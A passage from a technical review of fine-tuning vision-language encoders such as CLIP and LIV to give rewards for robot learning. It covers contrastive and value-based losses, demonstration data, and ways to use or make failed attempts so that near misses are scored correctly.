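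Xiao and colleagues started with 80,000 successful demonstrations in which operators controlled the robot remotely. For 2,800 of these, two annotators each saw the first and last images and wrote an instruction for getting from one to the other, which gave 5,600 captions. The researchers then fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders, using a small network to combine the embeddings of the two images before comparing them with the text. This lets the encoder distinguish opening a drawer from finding it already open, which a single image cannot show.

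The fine-tuned encoder then chose captions from a list of 18,719 for all 80,000 demonstrations. People checked its suggestions for 50 episodes. The top suggestion was true 68% of the time, and the 20th only 20% of the time. Requiring a probability of at least 0.3 raised accuracy to 76% but left only 17,013 labels. A reward threshold creates the same trade-off between precision and recall.

An error rate of 24% to 32% would be risky for a reward, even though choosing from thousands of sentences, many differing only in an object's colour or position, is harder than checking one goal. Imitation learning can tolerate wrong labels because the demonstrations are fixed. In this study, policies trained with the extra labels succeeded on 60% of new instructions, compared with 42.5% without them, even though nearly a third of the labels were wrong. A reinforcement learning agent chooses what to do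 next, so it can learn to repeat behaviour that the encoder wrongly rewards.

Xiao and colleagues also labelled the demonstrations with unadapted CLIP and with an encoder of the same design trained from random weights. Both were significantly less accurate than fine-tuned CLIP. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that both fine-tuning itself and the earlier web training help. But Mahmoudieh and colleagues found that training from scratch worked well. Their captions combined a few object names with a fixed list of relations, whereas Xiao and colleagues' annotators wrote freely about a real kitchen.

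The kitchen data would still be incomplete for training a reward, because the operators had discarded failed demonstrations. An encoder would be trained on many examples of objects placed in bowls but none of objects that landed just beside one. The captioned data should include such failures, so people would have to describe attempts that robotics researchers usually discard.

### When many images share a caption

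When the set of captions is small, InfoNCE can treat correct captions as mismatches. With Di Palo and colleagues' nine captions and Xiao and colleagues' batch size of 64, each image shares its caption with $63/9=7$ others on average if every caption is equally common. For each image, the loss counts only one of these eight identical captions as correct and treats the other seven as mismatches.

This does less harm than it might seem. Identical captions have identical embeddings, so all $m$ copies have the same similarity $s_+$ to the image. If $R$ is the sum of the exponential terms for all the other captions, the image's loss is

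$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{m\,e^{s_+/\tau}+R}=\log m-\log\frac{m\,e^{s_+/\tau}}{m\,e^{s_+/\tau}+R}.$$

The first term on the right is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The second falls as the correct caption becomes more likely than the different ones. Training still moves the image's embedding in the right direction, but with $m=8$ the loss cannot fall below $\log 8\approx 2.08$, compared with $\log 64\approx 4.16$ for random guessing. A loss that levels off near 2 could therefore mean that the encoder has learned the task almost perfectly.

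The other half of the loss matches each caption against the images, so the eight matching images compete for probability. Training lowers the score of any matching image that receives more than one eighth of the probability and raises the score of any that receives less, which pushes all images with the same caption towards the same score. This suits a yes-or-no reward, but a reward that should keep rising as the door opens needs captions that distinguish several degrees of openness.

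The serious problem arises when a different caption also describes the image. Suppose the robot is grasping the green object while the red one rests on the blue one. Two of the nine captions fit this image, but the image is paired with only one of them. The other appears about seven times in the batch, and each time the loss pushes the image away from a true description. This can lower recall. The same problem arises when people describe one action in different words, such as "pick up the apple" and "lift the fruit".

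Such conflicts should be less common in Xiao and colleagues' data. Their operators followed 551 commands, so the 5,600 captions average only about 10 per command. In a random batch of 64, roughly one image in ten would appear alongside another image's caption for the same command.

One remedy is to count every true caption as correct. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this by dividing the target probability equally among all captions in the batch that belong to the image's class. This changes the total loss over the batch only when the correct captions have different wording, because exact copies are interchangeable.

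*FaNe* (2025) instead uses a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not, so an image can have any number of correct captions. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss also sets an absolute level for a match, which may make the reward threshold easier to choose.

If a dataset doesn't record which captions mean the same thing, software can estimate it. *Towards a multimodal framework for remote sensing image change retrieval and captioning* (2024) flags pairs of satellite-image captions whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then either leaves them out of the loss or counts them as matches. This would need care with a robot, since "the door is open" and "the door is shut" might exceed the threshold despite having opposite meanings.

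Another option is to change the batches. *Learning from Failures* (2026) combines several image-classification datasets so that fewer examples in a batch share a label. For a robot, mixing images from several tasks would have a similar effect, although too much variety would bring back the easy comparisons of web training. With nine captions, a batch could also contain one image for each, which avoids repeated captions, but some images would still fit two captions.

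Correcting for repeated captions does not always help. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) reports that removing repeats from the loss gave no real gain in image classification, and accuracy fell by 1.3% on a task with only two classes. This fits the calculation above, where exact copies do little harm. The case for a correction is stronger when several different captions are true of one image. This correction is easy in a simulator, because the program that writes the captions can also list every caption that fits an image.

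## Fine-tuning on demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording that ends in success, so one sentence, such as "open the door", can caption the whole video. The simplest way to fine-tune CLIP on a demonstration is to pair the sentence with the final frame and continue training as with any captioned image. Pairing the sentence with every frame would be worse, because the encoder would also learn to match "open the door" with a shut door.

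If fine-tuning uses only the final frame of a 50-frame video, the scores of the other 49 frames change only as a side effect. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) plots the result on simulated kitchen tasks. After fine-tuning with CLIP's loss, the final frame and its sentence had almost identical embeddings, but the scores of earlier frames rose and fell unevenly. An agent that is still learning spends most of its time in those earlier states, where it would get poor guidance.

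The order of frames in a demonstration can guide fine-tuning without extra labels. In a competent demonstration, the task is closer to completion at frame 30 than at frame 20, so frame 30 should get a higher score.

### From frame order to a value function

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, turned frame order into a loss, known as VIP. It uses the last frame of a video, $o_T$, as the goal. Suppose an agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. The value of a frame is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come, so a frame $k$ steps before the goal has the value

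$$V=-(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})=-\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.98$, the value is about −31.8 at 50 steps from the goal, −9.1 at 10 steps and 0 at the goal. Neighbouring frames satisfy

$$V(o_t;o_T)=-1+\gamma V(o_{t+1};o_T).$$

Videos of people don't record actions that a robot could copy, so Ma and colleagues could not train a policy on them directly. They wrote down the problem of finding a policy that reaches the goal while staying close to the recorded behaviour, then derived its dual, an equivalent problem with different variables. If every action has a predictable outcome, the dual contains the value function but no actions. The resulting loss is

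$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}=-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_0;o_T)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(V(o_t;o_T)+1-\gamma V(o_{t+1};o_T)\big)\big].$$

The first term raises the value of the starting frame. The second penalises any frame whose value is too high compared with that of the next frame. To raise the starting frame's value without increasing this penalty, training must raise the second frame's value slightly more, then the third's, and so on up to the goal. The goal frame already has the highest possible similarity to itself, so the earlier frames' values settle below the goal's in increasing order.

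VIP uses the negative distance between two embeddings as the value. LIV divides their cosine similarity by $1-\gamma$, which multiplies it by 50 when $\gamma=0.98$. Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.60 to the goal and the next frame has 0.62. Their values are 30 and 31, and the exponent is $30+1-0.98\times31=0.62$. If the next frame's similarity drops to 0.58 instead, the exponent is 2.58, and this pair of frames counts about seven times as much in the average. The loss therefore concentrates on pairs of frames where similarity to the goal drops.

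In the VIP paper's final formula, the two distances in the exponent have the opposite signs from those in the paper's derivation. The formula above follows the derivation, as does the LIV paper.

### Replacing the goal image with a sentence

A user who specifies tasks in words has no goal image. LIV (Language-Image Value learning) therefore starts by putting the sentence $l$ in place of $o_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP-L}}=-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_0;l)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(V(o_t;l)+1-\gamma V(o_{t+1};l)\big)\big].$$

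Ma and colleagues then proved that CLIP's loss is a special case of this one. Take a "video" that consists of its final frame repeated, so that $o_0=o_t=o_{t+1}=o_T$. For one sentence, with $o'$ standing for a final frame drawn from the dataset, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\gamma)V(o_T;l)+\log\mathbb{E}_{o'}\big[\exp\big(1+(1-\gamma)V(o';l)\big)\big].$$

The 1 inside the exponential multiplies every term by $e$, so it comes out of the logarithm as a constant. Since $(1-\gamma)V$ is the cosine similarity $s$, the rest simplifies to

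$$1-\log\frac{e^{s(o_T,l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{o'}\big[e^{s(o',l)}\big]}.$$

This is InfoNCE with a temperature of 1, matching a sentence against images, plus a constant. (The average in the denominator differs from the usual sum only by another constant.)

The proof requires $o'$ to come from the whole dataset. If $o'$ came only from the video that the sentence describes, the numerator and denominator would cancel, and the loss would always equal 1. Frame order alone is therefore not enough for the encoder to learn which sentence belongs to which video, and training must include other videos for comparison.

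For fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues kept the image version of the value loss and added InfoNCE as a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LIV}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VIP}}(\text{frames, final frame})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}(\text{final frame, sentence}).$$

The first term orders the frames by their similarity to the final frame, and the second moves the final frame's embedding towards that of its sentence. If these two embeddings were identical, every frame would be equally similar to both, so scores against the sentence would put the frames in the same order. In practice the embeddings match only approximately, and if they have length 1, a frame's similarities to the final frame and to the sentence can differ by as much as $\sqrt{2-2s(o_T,l)}$, which is still 0.14 when $s(o_T,l)=0.99$.

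LIV's loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward for the sentence will rise. After fine-tuning with it, though, the measured scores against the image goal and the sentence both rose almost linearly and ended close together. Ma and colleagues averaged these scores over five demonstrations, one from each of five tasks. All five demonstrations were in the fine-tuning data, so the results don't show how the encoder scores new attempts.

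### Rewarding progress instead of similarity

Both papers reward the change in similarity from one frame to the next:

$$r_t=V(o_{t+1};l)-V(o_t;l).$$

This is a potential-based reward, where the "potential" is a score assigned to each state and the agent earns the difference when it moves between states. Here is an invented attempt at the door, with plain similarities in place of $V$:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
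|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Reward on arrival | | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

The rewards add up to 0.16, which is the last similarity minus the first. The intermediate scores cancel, so the agent gains no net reward by moving away from the handle and back.

The difference matters most when success ends the episode. If the reward were the similarity itself, the attempt above would earn 1.17 in four steps, while a gripper hovering at 0.30 for 100 steps would earn 30. With the potential-based reward, hovering earns 0.10 on arrival and nothing afterwards. When success doesn't end the episode, Ma and colleagues point out that the change leaves the best policy the same and makes it easier to learn. To see why, the reward can be split into two parts:

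$$r_t=\big(\gamma V(o_{t+1};l)-V(o_t;l)\big)+(1-\gamma)V(o_{t+1};l).$$

The first part is a standard form of reward shaping, which does not change which policy is best, and the second is the original similarity on a smaller scale.

However, a potential-based reward cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a near miss scores higher than a success, as in the earlier table of door scores, the agent still gains more by ending at the near miss.

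### Planning with the adapted reward

Ma and colleagues tested their rewards by planning, without training a policy on them. A planner proposed many sequences of actions, scored where each would lead, and used the scores to choose the robot's actions. Because all the sequences start from the same frame, ranking them by total potential-based reward is the same as ranking them by the similarity of their last frame.

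The adaptation data differed greatly between the two simulated settings. For Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm opens cabinets and turns on lights, the researchers used 50 demonstrations of each of five tasks, or 12,500 frames. For Meta-World, they used a published set of one million transitions, in 50,000 episodes of 20 steps. These episodes are not demonstrations in the ordinary sense, because the arm moved at random. A program had used the simulator's state to label each episode with every task the arm happened to complete, which produced 2,311 different descriptions.

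The table shows the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded:

| Encoder | Franka Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV, pre-trained on human videos only | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The second and third rows start from the same encoder and use the same data, so the difference between them shows the benefit of adding frame order. Adding it raised success by 12 percentage points in the simulated kitchen and about 15 in Meta-World. LIV's pre-training on about 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens added 5 to 10 points after adaptation, but without adaptation it achieved little in the simulated kitchen.

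These percentages come from an easier problem than learning a task from the reward alone. In the kitchen, the planner tested its sequences in the simulator itself, after a fixed movement had brought the gripper near the right object. In Meta-World, it used a network to predict future images. Many sequences probably ended partway through a task, so the ranking of unfinished states mattered, but the test doesn't show whether the reward rises steadily during an attempt.

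In-domain data also accounts for much of the Meta-World result. LOReL, a classifier trained to judge whether the change since the first frame completes an instruction, reached 47.9% without pre-training, slightly better than CLIP tuned with LIV's loss. It reached only 9.6% in the kitchen, where there was much less data.

A more thorough planner can perform worse with a faulty reward, because it is better at finding states that the reward scores too highly. When Ma and colleagues gave the Meta-World planner three rounds of optimisation instead of one, success fell from 18.2% to 14.7% with unadapted CLIP but rose from 55.2% to 57.8% with fine-tuned LIV. Success with CLIP tuned with LIV's loss stayed about the same, at 44.4%.

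The researchers also replaced the correct kitchen instructions with random ones. Fine-tuned LIV's success rate dropped from 20% to 0%, so its reward depended on the instruction. Without fine-tuning, R3M, another encoder trained on human videos, succeeded 8.8% of the time with correct instructions and 12.1% with random ones. Its training gave higher scores to frames farther apart in time, which usually look more different, so it rewarded almost any visible change. Fine-tuning R3M on the kitchen data removed this effect.

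The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from the earlier VIP paper, which used goal images instead of sentences. Ma and colleagues trained policies in Franka Kitchen with VIP's potential-based reward and reached about 40% success overall. Policies that used the same encoder with only a sparse task reward solved none of the tasks. VIP was trained on human videos, without in-domain data.

VIP also shows why it helps to start from a pre-trained encoder. On four real-robot tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a towel, policies using pre-trained VIP for both images and rewards succeeded on 60% to 100% of attempts. When the researchers trained VIP from scratch on only the roughly 20 demonstrations available for each task, every policy failed, and the robot's safety system stopped nearly all of them. The encoder had probably overfitted, learning details of those recordings that did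 not carry over to new attempts.

### Predicting the demonstrator's action

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, also used the actions recorded in robot or game demonstrations as supervision that needs no extra labelling. Their method, ARP, trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the action $a_t$ from the embeddings of two consecutive frames and the instruction. A wall's colour does not help predict the action, so this training should make the encoder less sensitive to backgrounds.

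With $h$ as the prediction network, $\ell$ as its error and $\beta$ as a weight, the full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARP}}={}&-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(o_0,l)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(s(o_t,l)+1-\gamma s(o_{t+1},l)\big)\big]\\&+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(h(f(o_t),f(o_{t+1}),g(l)),a_t\big)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The plus sign before the first term in the paper is probably a misprint, because Kim and colleagues describe the term as attracting the first frame to the goal, which requires LIV's minus sign. With a plus sign, training could also reduce the loss by lowering the similarity of every frame, including the successful ones.

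ARP uses the reward for imitation learning. It scores every frame of the demonstrations and gives the policy the sum of the remaining rewards as an extra input. In a new environment, the policy starts with a high target for this sum and subtracts each reward as it arrives. A rising similarity therefore indicates that the agent is making progress. ARP does not search for behaviour that maximises the reward, so it tests the reward less severely than reinforcement learning does.

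The main test used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right in the 500 demonstrations, so a policy could copy them by simply running right. At test time, the coin could be anywhere. The scores below are success rates as a percentage of an expert's:

| Source of the reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 63.3% |
| CLIP, tuned to predict actions | 67.3% |
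| CLIP, tuned on frame order | 70.4% |
| CLIP, tuned on both | 72.4% |
| Smaller network trained from scratch on both | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from frame order. The extra 2 points from action prediction are within the variation between the three runs. The network trained from scratch did no better than unadapted CLIP, which again suggests that pre-training matters, although the network's smaller size may also have contributed.

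The improvement also depended on training the policy to predict the remaining reward as well as the next action, as in the results above. Without the reward prediction, the policy scored 56.3% with either encoder.

ARP had a larger effect on a simulated robot arm learning to lift a cup. Kim and colleagues trained the policy on 100 demonstrations with the cup in one part of the table, then tested it with the cup elsewhere. They report a rise from 20.4% to 50.9%. The lower figure appears to be for MV-MWM, a similar policy that receives neither the instruction nor the reward, though the paper doesn't name the baseline in the sentence that gives these figures. ARP with unadapted CLIP performed about as well as MV-MWM, so nearly all of the gain seems to come from fine-tuning CLIP.

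Kim and colleagues also gave the agents instructions that were absent from the demonstrations. After training only on the yellow coin, agents had to find a blue gem. In a maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose a red diagonal line over a red straight line and a yellow gem. InstructRL is a policy that receives the instruction as text but no reward:

| Test | InstructRL | ARP, unadapted CLIP | ARP, fine-tuned CLIP |
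|---|---|---|---|
| Blue gem | 64.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Red diagonal line | 21.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

Most of ARP's advantage over InstructRL was already present with unadapted CLIP. Fine-tuning added 2 points for the gem, well within the variation between runs, and 5 for the line. It is encouraging that fine-tuning didn't lower either score, because ARP's loss never compares the instruction with other sentences, so training could have made the encoder ignore the text. ARP reduces this risk by training only small added layers, which limits how much the encoder can forget.

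### Comparing changes instead of final frames

LIV matches the sentence to the end of a video, but a command such as "open the microwave" describes a change. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *DecisionNCE*, therefore match the sentence to a change between two frames. They pick a random starting frame $o_n$ and a later frame $o_{n+m}$ from the same video, then score the pair in one of two ways:

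$$u_P=s(o_{n+m},l)-s(o_n,l),\qquad u_T=\cos\big(f(o_{n+m})-f(o_n),\,g(l)\big).$$

The first score, used in DecisionNCE-P, is the total potential-based reward between the two frames. The second, used in DecisionNCE-T, measures whether the image embedding moves in the direction of the text embedding. Playing the segment backwards, which turns opening a microwave into closing it, reverses the sign of both scores.

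The loss has the same form as InfoNCE, with segments of video in place of single images:

$$-\log\frac{\exp u(\text{segment}_i,l_i)}{\sum_j\exp u(\text{segment}_j,l_i)}.$$

Li and colleagues derive it from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one attempt over another. They assume that each segment is a better example of its own instruction than a segment from another video, so the captions supply the preferences without extra labelling.

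Random sampling also introduces frame order into training. A later frame has more possible starting frames before it, so it is the end of a segment more often. In a five-frame video, the last frame is about eight times as likely to be the end frame as the second. Training therefore moves later frames towards the sentence more often.

Li and colleagues trained their encoders on human kitchen videos and used them to plan in Franka Kitchen without any in-domain data. The average success rate was 1.6% with CLIP, 5.4% with LIV, 10.1% with DecisionNCE-P and 12.2% with DecisionNCE-T. The LIV paper used a different set-up, so its figures are not comparable with these. The results also do not show how well DecisionNCE would work for adaptation.

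Li and colleagues argue that combining two losses, as LIV does, depends on a weight that is hard to tune. Ma and colleagues report that equal weights worked for LIV in all their settings, which they attribute to the mathematical link between the two losses. However, when they combined CLIP's loss with a different loss based on frame order, training on Meta-World diverged at three of the four weights they tried, which supports part of Li and colleagues' argument.

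### Progress rewards since 2025

LIV assumes that a video ends when the task does. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) addresses recordings that continue into another action. It trains the image embeddings to change smoothly over time, then uses their cosine similarity to the instruction's embedding as the reward. In a kitchen video that continued after the cupboard was open, the reward for "open cupboard" peaked as that action finished and then declined. The main comparison covers only three clips.

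*TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model on expert videos to predict how far apart two frames are in time, then rewards the agent for reducing the predicted distance to completion. Like VIP, it needs no record of the expert's actions.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) replaces the encoder with a model that reasons in words. At each step, the model receives the goal, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate of progress. It writes what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a new estimate. This estimate is scaled and clipped to produce the reward. During training, the researchers sometimes withheld the previous estimate so that the model would not repeat its earlier mistakes.

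Several frames should help when a single image is not enough to judge a task, but written descriptions can also be wrong. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang and colleagues found that captions from a vision-language model often described progress that had not happened. One caption described a peg as "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table at the start of the task.

Demonstrations can also correct the scale of a reward without any training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tested RoboCLIP, which compares a video of the agent's attempt with a demonstration. RoboCLIP uses the dot product of the two embeddings, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Its rewards for different successful videos of the same Meta-World task varied by a factor of up to 1,000. The researchers cut three demonstrations into short clips, scored every clip, and used the 5th and 95th percentiles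 of the scores, $q_5$ and $q_{95}$, to rescale the reward:

$$r'=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\frac{r-q_5}{q_{95}-q_5}\Big)\Big).$$

This puts the reward between 0 and 1 but cannot correct its ranking. All scores above $q_{95}$ also become equal, so a near miss in that range would receive the same reward as a success.

### What demonstrations cannot teach

An encoder fine-tuned on successful demonstrations can satisfy every loss in this section by tracking the gripper and ignoring the door, as it can with captioned images that include no failures. The value loss compares frames within a successful video, and the contrastive losses compare videos of different tasks. Neither comparison includes an image of the gripper in the right place beside a shut door, the kind of image that LIV's pre-trained encoder scored too highly in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Predicting actions may not help either, because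 the arm's movement alone can reveal the action.

The random-instruction test doesn't rule out this problem, because it shows only that fine-tuned LIV distinguishes opening a microwave from turning on a light, two tasks that look different throughout. Telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task requires a finer distinction.

Frame order can still reveal some mistakes. When a robot lifted a hat much too high before putting it on a bottle, pre-trained LIV's score got worse during the detour. Kim and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts on the same CoinRun levels, measuring how often moments in one matched moments in the other in the policy's internal representation. Fine-tuning the reward reduced the match rate from 30% to 6%, so the policy distinguished success from failure more clearly, even though it had trained only on successes. But a failed CoinRun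 agent usually runs past a clearly visible coin, which is easier to recognise than a gripper narrowly missing a handle.

Ma and colleagues' Meta-World data did contain many failures, because an arm moving at random seldom completes a given task. These failures may be one reason the reward worked better in Meta-World than in the kitchen, but the Meta-World dataset was also 80 times larger, and random movements were enough to move the objects there.

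Extra demonstrations of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. The encoder needs failures, either recorded or manufactured out of successful videos.

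## Training on labelled successes and failures

A success label records whether an attempt completed the task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can separate images that fit the same caption about equally well. For example, "open the door" fits an image of a gripper beside the handle of a shut door almost as well as it fits an image of a finished attempt, but the first image gets a 0 and the second a 1. The person labelling doesn't have to describe what went wrong.

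### The classification loss

Most researchers train on these labels with binary cross-entropy. For an image $o_i$ with instruction $l_i$ and label $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],\qquad p_i=\sigma\big(a\,s(o_i,l_i)+b\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $a$ and $b$ are a learned scale and offset. If a near miss gets a probability of 0.6, it adds 0.92 to the sum, while a success with the same probability adds only 0.51. Training lowers the score of the near miss and raises that of the success. The loss also sets an absolute level for the scores, so 0.5 is a natural threshold.

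Learning only $a$ and $b$ would not be enough, because rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking. Training has to update the encoder or a projection head on top of it to correct the ranking.

A classifier trained on both successes and failures can tell them apart much better than similarity to the goal does. *WorldGuide* (2026) compared the two methods using features from a model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change, rather than from CLIP. Similarity to the goal ranked successes above failures in only 47% to 50% of pairs, no better than guessing. The classifier ranked 87% of pairs correctly, even though it scored the failures before the error had happened.

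Failures often far outnumber successes, which makes plain accuracy misleading. If nine frames in ten show failures, a classifier that always predicts failure is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which would be 50% for that classifier. *WMPO* (2025), which trains a success classifier on short video clips, also balances the two classes in every training batch.

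### Making the score depend on the instruction

The simplest success classifier ignores language. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier on top of a frozen image network for each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a peg. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85. This works for a factory with a fixed list of tasks, but each new task needs new labels.

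Giving the classifier the text embedding does not by itself solve this. Suppose a linear layer receives the image and text embeddings side by side. Its output is

$$w_1\cdot f(o)+w_2\cdot g(l)+b,$$

so the instruction adds the same amount to the score of every image. The layer would rank images identically for "open the door" and "close the door". The two embeddings have to interact, for example through a learned matrix $W$:

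$$p=\sigma\big(f(o)^\top W\,g(l)+b\big).$$

If $W$ is the identity matrix and both embeddings have length 1, the product is the cosine similarity. A network with at least one hidden layer can also combine the embeddings in this way.

The training data must then include cases where the instruction matters, such as an open door labelled 1 for "open the door" and 0 for "close the door". Without them, a classifier can do well by recognising which images look like the end of a task. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) reports a related weakness in a classifier-like score built on the features of Pi0.5, a robot policy that takes instructions. For the same image, the original instruction scored higher than a replacement in only 53.7% of cases.

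### Where failures come from

Moving the arm at random produces failures with little effort, but the arm seldom gets near the handle, so most of these failures are easy to recognise. Partly trained policies and slightly disturbed successes produce more near misses. *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these sources and found that mixing random failures with near misses gave better results than using either alone.

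Researchers disagree about how hard failures are to collect. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) describes them as easier to generate than successes and fairly inexpensive, whereas Zhang and colleagues call them a great burden on the people collecting demonstrations in *ReWiND* (2025). Both can be right, because a simulator can run and label thousands of failed attempts automatically, but on a real robot someone usually has to put the objects back and judge the outcome.

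Human judges also make errors. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, asked people to mark whether and when an agent in a simulated house had completed its task. They settled disagreements about the outcome by majority vote. Because of these disagreements, human balanced accuracy was only about 88%.

Labels are most useful for images that the current classifier gets wrong. *AutoEval* (2025) hand-labelled about 1,000 images for each robot scene, aiming for more than 95% accuracy. When a classifier fell short, *AutoEval* ran it on the robot, collected the images it got wrong and trained on those too. These hard examples can be collected before any policy trains on the reward.

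### Making failures from successful videos

When no failures are available, early frames of a demonstration can be used as failures because the task is not yet finished. However, these frames rarely resemble near misses, since the arm is usually far from its final position. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained a video classifier for each group of tasks on just 10 expert demonstrations, using early segments and segments from other tasks as failures. With so little data, the classifier overfitted. At the planned threshold of 0.9, it accepted almost none of the policy's attempts, so the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.5.

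*RoboReward* (2026) creates more varied failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short so that the attempt looks unfinished. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot". Simulators offer more control because a program can produce specific mistakes. The reward model in *DenseReward* (2026) had an average error of 0.081 in its progress estimates when its training data included such failures, compared with 0.131 without them.

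*ReWiND* makes failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and picks it up, reversing the video just after the grasp makes it look as though the robot dropped the cup. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick a random frame $i$ in a successful video of $T$ frames and discard everything after it.
2. Append the previous $k$ frames in reverse order.
3. Train the model to predict progress that rises until frame $i$ and then falls.

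For a video of 50 frames with $i=30$ and $k=10$, the target rises to 0.6 and then drops to 0.4. The loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},l)-\frac tT\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},o_{i-1:i-t}],l)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the predicted progress given all the frames so far. A further loss term pairs each instruction with an unrelated video and sets the target to 0 throughout, which makes the instruction matter.

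Zhang and colleagues trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 Meta-World tasks, along with about 356,000 recordings from other robots. On 17 other tasks, the reward's rank correlation with the correct order of failures, near-successes and successes was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. Removing the Meta-World demonstrations but keeping the other robots' recordings reduced the correlation to 0.18. LIV fine-tuned on the same Meta-World demonstrations reached 0.47.

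Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on eight new Meta-World tasks. The success rate, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 79%, compared with 40% for the next-best reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised the success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. Both sets of policies also received a bonus for success, so the learned reward did not have to identify success on its own. In the robot experiments, a person provided this bonus. Zhang and colleagues considered applying a threshold to the predicted progress instead, but its range varied too much between new tasks. They did not train policies without rewinding, so its separate effect on policy success is unknown.

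Rewinding would not help a reward that scores one image at a time. In the loss above, frame 25 has a target of 0.5 whether the video runs forwards or backwards, so the reversed part only repeats earlier examples. ReWiND benefits because it adds a small transformer that takes the whole sequence as input, on top of frozen image (DINOv2) and text (MiniLM) encoders. A CLIP encoder would need a similar addition to benefit from rewinding.

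None of these edits produces the near miss from the door task, in which the gripper reaches its final position but the door is not open. Every frame of a cut or reversed video comes from a success, where the gripper is in that position only when the door is open. Examples of this failure have to be recorded on a robot or in a simulator.

### Failure prompts

In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues adapted Singularity, a video-language model they had already fine-tuned on more than 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. The model embeds a clip and a sentence, and the reward is the similarity between the two embeddings, so it is closer to CLIP than to the models that answer questions in words.

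Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that binary cross-entropy can make a model favour the successes in its training data and score everything else too low. Their version of the loss may have made this worse. It uses $\sigma(v\cdot t)$, where $v$ is the video embedding and $t$ is the instruction embedding, with no scale or offset. Both vectors have length 1, so the probability always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The loss therefore keeps pushing the similarity of every failure towards −1, even though a video of a failed attempt to close a drawer is much more relevant to "closing drawer" than a video of a cup is.

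Their alternative sorts each task's failures into groups and gives each group a text embedding of its own. After every pass through the data, a clustering algorithm divides the failed videos of a task into three groups with similar embeddings. For the drawer, one group contained arms moving at random, another contained arms that closed the drawer and reopened it, and the third contained arms that lined up with the drawer but did not close it. Each group has a failure prompt, a few learned vectors that go in front of the instruction before it enters the text encoder. Let $u_k$ be the resulting embedding for group $k$. A successful video has the loss

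$$-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_k e^{v\cdot u_k/\tau}},$$

where the first sum covers the instructions in the batch. This is InfoNCE with the failure texts as additional wrong answers. A failed video from group $k^*$ has the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot u_{k^*}/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot t/\tau}+\sum_k e^{v\cdot u_k/\tau}}.$$

The paper's formulas omit the negative logarithm. A failed video only has to match its failure text better than it matches the plain instruction, so it can stay fairly close to both. The loss for successful videos also applies to human videos, and a third loss brings robot videos closer to human videos of the same action. At test time, the reward uses only the plain instruction, so a new task needs no failure prompts.

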